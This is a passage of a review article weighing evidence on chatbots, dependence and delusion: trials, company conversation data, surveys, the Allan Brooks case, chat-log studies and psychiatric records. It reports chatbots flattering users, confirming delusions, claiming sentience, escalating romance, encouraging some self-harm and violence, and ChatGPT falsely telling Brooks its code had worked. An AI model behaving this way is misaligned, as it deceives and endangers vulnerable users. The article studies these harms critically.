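This is good evidence that secretly steering a chatbot's users on a single policy is inefficient, though even a one-point shift could decide a close vote. It's weaker evidence about a company that slants answers on many subjects at once or trains its model to persuade. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them more wary.

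### Why this doesn't settle the question of dependence

Velez and colleagues didn't measure dependence, and it is hard to infer from their result. People in the hidden-argument group had about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks, and the chatbot argued the assigned side in an average of only 1.2 of them. A habit of flattering the user or acting like a friend doesn't depend on a suitable moment in the conversation, so it could have appeared in all 65.

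The outcomes also differ. Someone's view of basic income also depends on the news, their friends and their party, and many of these influences counter what a chatbot says. Attachment is to the chatbot itself, and a person who enjoys its company can come back as often as they like, so attachment can increase the exposure that produced it.

An average can also hide rare harm. If a chatbot made one user in a thousand severely dependent, there would be only one or two cases among 1,422 people, too few to noticeably change an average or to distinguish from chance.

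### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Some trials have measured loneliness, attachment and dependence directly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's own choice).

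Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence (distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences).

The assigned conditions made little difference. For the same amount of daily use, people assigned either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Those assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent. The regression coefficients for all these differences were 0.11 or less, on scales of four or five points.

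Even these small effects need careful interpretation, because people assigned to a voice also used the chatbot for longer, 5.6 to 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people with equal use partly undoes the random assignment, since people who type for six minutes a day may differ from those who talk for that long.

The trial's best-known result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it. The researchers didn't assign the amount of time, so this is a correlation. They adjusted for people's starting scores, which makes it less likely that heavy users had been lonelier from the start. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result.

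On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the study had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot.

### Chatbots that seek a relationship

A later British trial varied how hard the chatbot tried to befriend people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 people talk to a version of Meta's Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

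The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to or subtracted from its internal activity while it wrote. Adding the vector made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences, and show interest in the person, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. This let them set warmth precisely at five levels from −1 to +1, which participants couldn't easily change by asking the model to behave differently. The typical model released in 2025 would score about +0.28, which is somewhat friendly.

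At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging than before and the cold ones more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. A developer who chooses between models by users' first impressions will therefore overestimate how much people will like the relationship-seeking one a month later.

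Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with a warm version were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended, felt 10.3 points better understood and relied on the chatbot 2.7 points more. Sadness at parting grew over the month, faster with the warmer versions, while the feeling of being understood declined. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest put some people off. Participants also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, although four weeks of conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

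Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, where people increasingly want something while liking it less. The comparison is suggestive, but the evidence is fairly thin. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access to the chatbot, and people can be sorry to see something end without depending on it. The evidence for a difference between the warm and cold versions is stronger, because the researchers assigned those at random. It shows that a developer's choice of how warmly a chatbot behaves can cause at least mild attachment.

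People assigned to discuss emotional topics relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more than those who discussed politics, and the gap widened over the month. This is another reason not to draw conclusions about dependence from experiments on political opinions.

### Memory and advice from other people

In the British trial, access to earlier conversations didn't make the chatbot more likeable or engaging. A newer trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result for closeness. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot remembered nothing, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third had a profile of the person from a long questionnaire.

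People felt closer to the chatbot each day, but no more so with the versions that had information about them. They also became more willing to take its advice. Repeated use seems to have had more effect than memory, though five days may be too short for a chatbot to store much important information about someone.

The trial also measured how comfortable people were asking others for advice. After five days, people using the version without memory or the version with summaries were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts than at the start. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so something else could have caused the decline. But people whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile showed no such decline for friends and experts, and for experts the difference from the version without memory was statistically significant.

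The researchers suspect that a chatbot which draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a person, but they haven't tested this. *Tailored to you* cites related work by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), which found that repeated exposure to sycophantic advice affected people's satisfaction with their social lives.

None of these trials shows that chatbots cause dependence in the full sense. They measured feelings and intentions over a few days or weeks, and they didn't follow people who were trying to stop. Participants also used the chatbots very little. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Someone who talks to a persona for three hours a day exceeds the average participant's four-week total in a single day.

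## Company data and surveys of everyday use

AI companies store their users' conversations. These users include people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, whom researchers would struggle to recruit. Anthropic and OpenAI have published counts from these records. The counts cover far more people than any experiment, and these people chose what to talk about. But the counts have no control group, so they can't show what these people would have believed or done without a chatbot.

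### How a model rated 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, randomly sampled about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read the conversations. A small model first discarded those with little relevance to the study, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each for disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

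The rating scale had four levels, from none to severe. For beliefs, the potential was mild if Claude let a wrong statistic pass, moderate if it endorsed a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or made up information. For actions, a mild case was someone asking whether to send a message now, and a severe case was someone handing over many decisions in several parts of their life. The model was instructed to rate more severely when more was at stake and to ignore role-play that the user knew was fiction.

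The model also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to Claude, reliance on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the model rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
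| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating Claude as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Although severe cases are rare, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would, at these rates, have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users. These are numbers of conversations, so they could come from many people who each had one such conversation or from far fewer who had one every day.

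The severe rates are also less certain than they look. One person checked Opus 4.5's ratings by labelling 50 conversations on all seven scales. It gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is good agreement for a subjective task, but one-level errors could still inflate the severe rate, because moderate potential for distorted beliefs is about five times as common as severe. If the model rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about half of the severe total.

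The results contain some errors. For example, the scale for treating Claude as an authority also included users who did the opposite and made Claude call them "Master". This may partly explain why severe cases outnumber moderate ones only on this scale.

### Where the risk is, and what people did

Sharma and colleagues found that the share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential varied widely by topic. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A chatbot that people use less for programming and more for talking about relationships could therefore have a much higher overall rate, even if it behaved exactly like Claude.

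In conversations that might distort beliefs, Claude most often agreed too readily, with words such as "CONFIRMED", and users then built on its answer. It seldom invented anything. Some of these users believed that they were prophets or that intelligence agencies were following them. But the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. Under the rating rules, telling a user that a woman "definitely wants" him counts as distorting reality, because Claude can't know this. So a high rating doesn't necessarily mean that the user was deluded.

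Users seeking value judgements typically asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude told them that their partner was "toxic" or a narcissist. Users seeking help with actions asked for a script. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote full romantic messages, including emojis, and advised users to wait three or four hours before sending them. Users rarely objected. Anthropic concludes that people voluntarily let Claude judge for them, and that Claude does so when it should redirect them.

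A few conversations contained signs that the risk had become real. In 0.048% of the sample, or about 720 conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended. In a further 0.018%, or about 270 conversations, the user had typically sent a message written by Claude or with its coaching, then expressed regret in comments such as "it wasn't me".

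Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, since not every user who has regrets reports them. But the rates could also be too high, because the researchers tuned this part of the rating on only a handful of real examples. A transcript also can't show whether someone did what they described, or whether they already held the belief before the chat.

Disempowerment potential was more common when the amplifying factors were more severe, which fits the idea that lonely or distressed users are at greater risk. But the same model rated both from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation may simply have scored high on both.

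### Approval ratings and the rise during 2025

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and for those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. It was below average only when users had apparently acted against their own values, which they often regretted.

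People who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. But the pattern matches the results of the randomised experiments on quarrels, and adds to the evidence that training on raw user approval rewards some answers it shouldn't.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a more careful training signal would correct this. They used a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, which Anthropic had built to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, they generated 32 answers and picked the ones the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, whereas selecting for raw approval might have increased it.

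Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 rated conversations to look for changes between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. They considered several explanations:

- **New models.** Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the increase. But the rates rose over several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump.
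- **More personal topics.** These did become more common, but the rates also rose within the riskiest topics, so this can't be the whole explanation.
- **More openness.** As people got used to Claude, they may have told it more about their troubles.
- **Different feedback.** As Claude improved, fewer people may have complained about broken code, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of those rated.

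The researchers can't tell how much each of these contributed. The support group's reports of harm from chatbots cluster around the same time. OpenAI's flattering update can't have changed how Claude behaved, so the rise among Claude users is a reason to look for broader causes as well, including the growing publicity about such harms.

### Flattery in personal advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, leaving about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives, most often about health or their career.

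A model classified Claude as sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations, but the rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. The rate was also 18% when people pushed back against Claude's answers, compared with 9% when they didn't. People pushed back most in conversations about relationships, and Claude usually had only one side of the story.

The 38% rate of sycophancy in spiritual conversations is striking because a user in one of these conversations might come to believe that they have a cosmic mission. But sycophancy here includes excessive praise and backing down too easily, which are much milder than confirming a delusion. Researchers can truthfully report that Claude goes wrong in 1 conversation in 4 or 1 in 1,300, depending on where they set the threshold and which conversations they include.

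Anthropic used these findings to write training examples about relationships. Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, in tests that started from conversations where earlier versions had flattered the user. The company notes that much else changed between the two versions, so it can't say how much the new examples helped.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

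OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of users who show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality), mania (extreme energy and elation or irritability) or suicide planning, or who seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that the company's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. The table uses that figure to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

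| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong to more than one category, so the numbers can't be added together. Each number also covers only a single week, so if different people show these signs in different weeks, the total over a year is much higher.

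OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a higher user count, more than 900 million in February 2026, but no new percentages. If 0.07% of users still showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, that would be at least 630,000 people in February and 840,000 of December's 1.2 billion users. These estimates are rough because the percentage dates from October 2025, and OpenAI has since changed its models and removed GPT-4o.

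OpenAI warns that counting rare events produces false alarms. In an invented example, 500 of every million users are in crisis. The detector catches 400 of them but also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, or about 300 people. The company would then report 700 per million, or 0.07%, although more than 40% of those people are not in crisis. OpenAI didn't publish its detector's error rates, so outsiders can't correct for this.

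The percentages also don't show how ChatGPT responded. OpenAI says an update to GPT-5 reduced answers that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in these kinds of conversation. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult examples found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, though they agreed with one another about what counted as a good answer only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Affected users and harmed users

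Many people have psychotic or manic episodes without ever using a chatbot, so OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 is not a count of people whom ChatGPT has made psychotic. The World Health Organization has estimated that about 1 in 300 people worldwide have schizophrenia and about 1 in 200 have bipolar disorder, which causes mania. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, 800 million of them would include nearly 7 million people with one of these illnesses, about twelve times OpenAI's estimate.

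If one in twelve of those people wrote something in a given week that revealed their symptoms, OpenAI would get its figure of 0.07% even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone. This comparison is crude, because most people with these diagnoses are not in crisis in any particular week, ChatGPT's users are not typical of the world's population, and other conditions can also cause psychosis. But it shows that illness alone might produce a count this high.

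The comparison also doesn't rule out harm from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had caused 20,000 of the 560,000 cases, the rate without them would have been 0.0675%, which still rounds to 0.07%. Serious harm to thousands of people could therefore be invisible in this figure. ChatGPT might also make existing illness worse, or help some people by persuading them to see a doctor, without necessarily changing the weekly count.

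To estimate the harm, researchers would need to compare new cases among users with new cases among similar people who don't use chatbots, or use the same detection method before and after a company changes its model to see whether the rate changes. The figure of 1 in 300 Claude conversations with a severely vulnerable user doesn't measure harm caused by the chatbot either, since people often turn to a chatbot because they are already in trouble.

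### Surveys of emotional use and companionship

Surveys include people who use any company's chatbot, or none. For the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. They found that 49% used chatbots. Of these users, 20% had turned to one for emotional support or advice and 8% for companionship, or 10% and 4% of all adults. Pew's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over.

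Most users thought chatbots made no difference to their happiness (74%) or their relationships (72%). On happiness, 16% thought chatbots helped and 9% thought they hurt, compared with 13% and 15% on relationships. People may be poor judges of such effects, especially if a chatbot has gradually taken up time they used to spend with friends.

Teenagers use chatbots in similar ways. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports another Pew survey, in which 16% of American teenagers used AI for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

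Other surveys give higher figures because they cover more kinds of use. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of American adults use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes, including entertaining themselves, rehearsing situations they might face and easing loneliness. A third of these users, or about 9% of all adults, considered their AI a friend. That is more than twice the share who told Pew they used chatbots for companionship, so some people may regard a chatbot as a friend without thinking they use it for company.

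The public worries more about chatbot users than users worry about themselves. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* reports that in June 2026, 39% of American adults thought chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought they do more to help. Among adults under 30, the age group most likely to seek emotional support from chatbots, 49% thought chatbots do more to hurt. These answers are opinions, which press coverage of tragic cases may have shaped, and not evidence of harm.

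Pew's February survey has a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, which covers only random sampling error. The overall response rate was 3%, counting everyone who declined to join Pew's panel or later left it. Pew adjusts its results to match the adult population, but it can't fully correct for people who avoid surveys because they are isolated or unwell. A survey of 5,000 people would also include too few people with severe dependence or delusions to study them.

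### What follows from companies holding the data

Surveys can measure how many people seek comfort from chatbots, and company records can show which conversations go wrong, but neither shows much about the rest of a user's life. Newsday quotes a man with an AI "personal coach" who wondered whether he was isolating himself and had to remind himself to talk to other people. Someone reading his chats might see only sensible questions about work. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, but it couldn't tell whom the rest would have asked, or whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

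Outsiders also depend on what the companies decide to count and publish. OpenAI defines the signs of a crisis, detects them, and judges whether its own model responded well. It warns that future figures may not be comparable with past ones because its methods will change. It also has a financial interest in these figures, since it is defending a group of lawsuits in California over ChatGPT and mental health. Anthropic has a similar interest in looking safe, although it published the awkward finding that users prefer some of Claude's riskier conversations.

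Sharma and colleagues released their rating instructions, so another company could apply them to its own chatbot. The results would be fairer to compare than OpenAI's 0.07% of users and Anthropic's 1 in 1,300 conversations, which measure different things. Independent researchers still couldn't check the original ratings without access to private chats, which users may reasonably not want strangers to read.

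Companies are also best placed to find out how chatbots affect people. With users' consent, they could survey participants in A/B tests months later about their sleep, friendships and beliefs, and let independent researchers analyse the answers.

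## Accounts, chat logs and clinical records of harm

A company can count worrying conversations with its chatbot without knowing what happened to the users afterwards. Researchers have learned more about that from users who say a chatbot harmed them, from those users' relatives and from medical records. But with these sources, researchers start with people who were harmed and look back, so they can't tell how common the harm is and have difficulty establishing its causes.

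The press often calls such cases "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that they typically involve delusions rather than hallucinations or disordered thinking, and that nobody has established that chatbots cause them.

### Allan Brooks and "Lawrence"

On 6 May 2025 Allan Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and then asked ChatGPT to explain the number. Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from outside Toronto, had no history of mental illness. He had used the chatbot for a couple of years, for recipes and for comfort during his divorce. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) follows the next three weeks almost day by day. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times article from August 2025, draws on the full transcript, in which Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

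Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful", and within 36 messages it was comparing him to the most advanced thinkers in physics. He objected that he hadn't finished high school, and it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. That night he asked whether he sounded delusional. It said he didn't. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time.

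Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence. It claimed that their theory could break the encryption that protects banks and governments. It had written real programs to test this, but when they made little progress it falsely told him that they had worked, and he didn't know enough to notice. On 15 May he began warning security agencies. Hardly anyone replied, and the chatbot told him that at least one agency was probably watching him. He started checking the street for a black van. By then he was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, eating and sleeping little, and smoking more cannabis than usual.

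Brooks's brother told him he had delusions of grandeur, and Brooks began to play down the project around his brother. When Brooks mentioned this to Lawrence, it wrote a long rebuttal of the brother's view, saying that not everyone was ready to see what Brooks had seen. This is a mild version of what Lifton called milieu control, though Lawrence could not stop the brother from visiting again.

Brooks also consulted Google's Gemini, which first replied that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory worked. On 24 May he opened a new chat and asked more neutrally how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. Brooks then passed messages between Gemini and Lawrence for half an hour, until Lawrence said that it had made everything up.

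The newspaper's reporters thought Gemini rejected the story because it was given all of it at once rather than piece by piece. When they gave Gemini and Claude parts of the original conversation to continue, both accepted the story much as ChatGPT had. But Gemini's first answer suggests that starting a new conversation wasn't enough, and that Brooks also had to ask the question in a way that didn't invite praise.

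Milton connects the episode with ChatGPT's wider memory. But according to OpenAI, free users didn't get that feature until June, and Brooks had a free account when the flattery began. OpenAI had also withdrawn its notoriously flattering update a week before that. The ordinary version of ChatGPT seems to have been enough to start the episode.

Brooks had suicidal thoughts after he stopped believing the illusion. He began seeing a therapist in July, told his story to the press, joined a group of lawsuits against OpenAI and helped found a support group. He said in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) that if this were a disease, "the cure is human connection".

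### Chat logs from 19 users

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people who had come to psychological harm, by their own account or their family's. One of the 19 died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. One user asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another decided to tell space agencies about a way to see into the future.

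The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 labels for things that users and chatbots did. They then used a version of Google's Gemini 3 to score how well each label fitted every message, given the three messages before it. To check the model, three people labelled each of 560 messages without seeing its answers. The model agreed with the majority of the three 78% of the time. Most of its errors were labels it shouldn't have applied, and the human majority confirmed only 61% of the labels it gave.

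The table shows how often some of the labels occurred and how often people confirmed them. The shares are averages across users, so one person with 121,415 messages does not dominate the results.

| Label | Share of that party's messages | Labels confirmed in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 38% | 4 of 13 |
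| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9% | 11 of 12 |
| User expresses a delusion | 16% | 8 of 12 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 6% | 9 of 12 |

The figures for sentience and romance are therefore fairly reliable, but the figure for grand significance could be several times too high. Moore and colleagues also report that at least 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. But their definition of sycophancy includes restating what the user has said, which good therapists also do.

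The chatbot claimed or implied sentience in 18 of the 19 logs, and all 19 users wrote as if they believed it was sentient. Fifteen users expressed romantic interest in at least five messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that romantic talk may keep people chatting, but their analysis can't show this because it compares messages at the same relative point in a conversation. Halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages, 500 remain, whatever the message at that point says. The result therefore shows only that romantic messages are concentrated in long conversations.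 This could be because romantic talk prolongs conversations or because it takes many messages to develop.

Two of the researchers read every message that the model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. When people expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66% of cases, discouraged self-harm or mentioned sources of help in 56%, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. When people expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in only 17% of cases.

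It is unclear how often the chatbot encouraged violence. The paper gives 33% in one place and 17% in another, and both figures rely on the model's labels for the chatbot's replies. People confirmed only three in ten of those labels. Only two users wrote five or more violent messages, so either percentage describes very few people. Still, some replies were plainly dangerous. One user wanted to kill the staff of an AI company that he believed had killed his "AI girlfriend", and the chatbot suggested that he bring her back first and then take revenge with her at his side.

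The study's greatest weakness is its lack of a comparison group. The researchers didn't apply the same labels to the conversations of people who used the same chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm, so we can't tell whether affirmation in 65% of messages is unusual. A novelist who spends months discussing a plot with a chatbot might receive as much. All 19 logs contained signs of delusion because the researchers excluded logs that didn't, so this isn't a finding. They also say that their labels describe these conversations and can't identify delusional ones.

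### The Human Line Project and its 185 reports

Many of the logs came through the Human Line Project, the support group that Brooks helped to found. According to Michigan Public, the group began after a relative of Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital against their will. Brisson looked on Reddit for people with similar stories and wrote to about 25 of them. About ten replied, and six described a death or a stay in hospital. The group now has around 200 members, who talk on the chat platform Discord and in weekly calls. Its moderators stress that it doesn't replace professional therapy.

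The 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed came from the group's online form. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that 102 reports (55.1%) described delusions, most often grandiose. In 50 of those 102 (49.0%), the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. The true share may be higher, because the group didn't systematically ask about validation and many relatives had probably never seen the chats. Only three of the 185 reports clearly described a chatbot challenging someone's beliefs.

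Of all the reports, 56.8% mentioned isolation, 33.0% a relationship breakdown, 21.1% a hospital admission and 16.8% a job loss. Four relatives or friends reported a death by suicide. The two kinds of report differ considerably.

| Feature of the report | Users (95) | Relatives and others (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
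| Job loss | 14% | 20% |
| Admission to hospital | 20% | 22% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 38% | 26% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

Part of the gap comes from what each group could see. Relatives can report a loss of insight that someone in the middle of a delusion can hardly recognise, and users know what the chatbot wrote. The form for relatives also asked directly whether the person had become isolated, which probably accounts for some of the 84%.

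Morrin and colleagues add that relatives may have reported more severe cases. That is plausible for delusions, but hospital admission, which is less a matter of perspective, was about equally common in both groups. The difference in overall severity may therefore be smaller than most rows of the table suggest.

The same problem affects the figures on earlier illness. Overall, 32.4% of the reports mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis, but the relatives' form didn't ask about diagnoses, so the other people hadn't necessarily been healthy. Among users who reported for themselves, 55% had a previous diagnosis, though only 8% had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder.

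Recruitment probably explains some of the clustering of harm in mid-2025, in addition to the growth in use and the changes to ChatGPT. The reports start on 7 August 2025, the same month the New York Times published Brooks's story. James read it while he was still trying to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI, on which he had spent $900. He recognised himself in the story and contacted the group. Others with recent troubles would have had the same reason to come forward, while someone who recovered in 2024 might never have heard of the form.

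Brisson is a co-author of the analysis, but researchers at King's College London did the coding independently. They describe the reports as an early warning signal, and the data can't support more than that.

### What people say about it afterwards

Interviews give a better idea of how these beliefs develop. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who reported such spirals. They often began by using a chatbot for practical or creative work. Over time, they came to treat it as a confidant or a collaborator on an expansive theory, and its praise made it seem like an intellectual authority. Several came to believe it was alive. Some applied for patents or contacted outsiders, and some lost sleep or money.

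The project's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), quotes several participants. One says that the chatbot plays on a longing for "discovery and visibility and validation". Another says they began to recover by doing things unrelated to technology. A third says they won't give up chatbots because they make work go faster.

These interviews, the chat logs and the 185 reports describe a similar typical course of events, but they aren't independent of one another. Many of the people interviewed had also contributed chat logs, and the Human Line Project supplied both logs and reports. Its members study and discuss one another's experiences, so they may have come to describe them in similar terms.

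### Medical records

Medical records avoid this problem because they include patients who have never heard of the group. In 2023, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. To look for cases, his colleague Sidse Godske Olsen and others searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". PsyPost reports that the search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and concluded that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 of these patients, including 11 whose delusions had worsened. Others had suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

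Fortune (2026) reports that chatbots relieved loneliness in 32 documented cases, nearly as many as the 38 with apparent harm. Neither number is much help in estimating how common such effects are. Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard as calling the harmful cases "the tip of the iceberg", since the search could find only what staff had written down. The search would also have missed any helpful cases that staff didn't record, and a psychiatrist may be less likely to note a good experience with a chatbot than a harmful one.

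Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. They found 73 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI, and sorted them into three groups for comparison.

| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
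|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use seemed to worsen the psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| AI featured in a delusion, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

Bergson and colleagues conclude that people may be especially vulnerable to chatbots early in a psychotic illness. Alternatively, doctors may ask newly ill patients more questions and so hear more about chatbots. The groups didn't differ significantly in their psychiatric histories, and 25 of the 28 patients in the first group had a history of taking psychiatric medication.

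*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) is a case report on a man in his thirties who took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event and then slept for about five hours in total over six nights. He told GPT-4o that he had "completed life" and might have created a parallel universe. It gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also told him that his brain was "finally unboxed". When he asked about mania, it suggested that his willingness to ask was a sign of strength.

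In the emergency department he refused an antipsychotic drug, citing the chatbot's advice. Doctors detained him under mental health law, and his care plan included the words "no ChatGPT". He recovered over the following weeks and later called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". Shah and Morrin consider the drugs he had taken the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

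In other case reports, the chatbot's role is also hard to separate from other possible causes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a 26-year-old woman who thought she could digitally resurrect a dead sibling. She had not slept for 36 hours and had resumed taking stimulants. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her log began three months before she came to hospital, but she arrived with a fever and fluctuating confusion, which can indicate a physical illness. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who already believed he was receiving coded messages from online media when treatment began. He started spending most evenings with a chatbot only afterwards.

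### Cause, aggravation or theme

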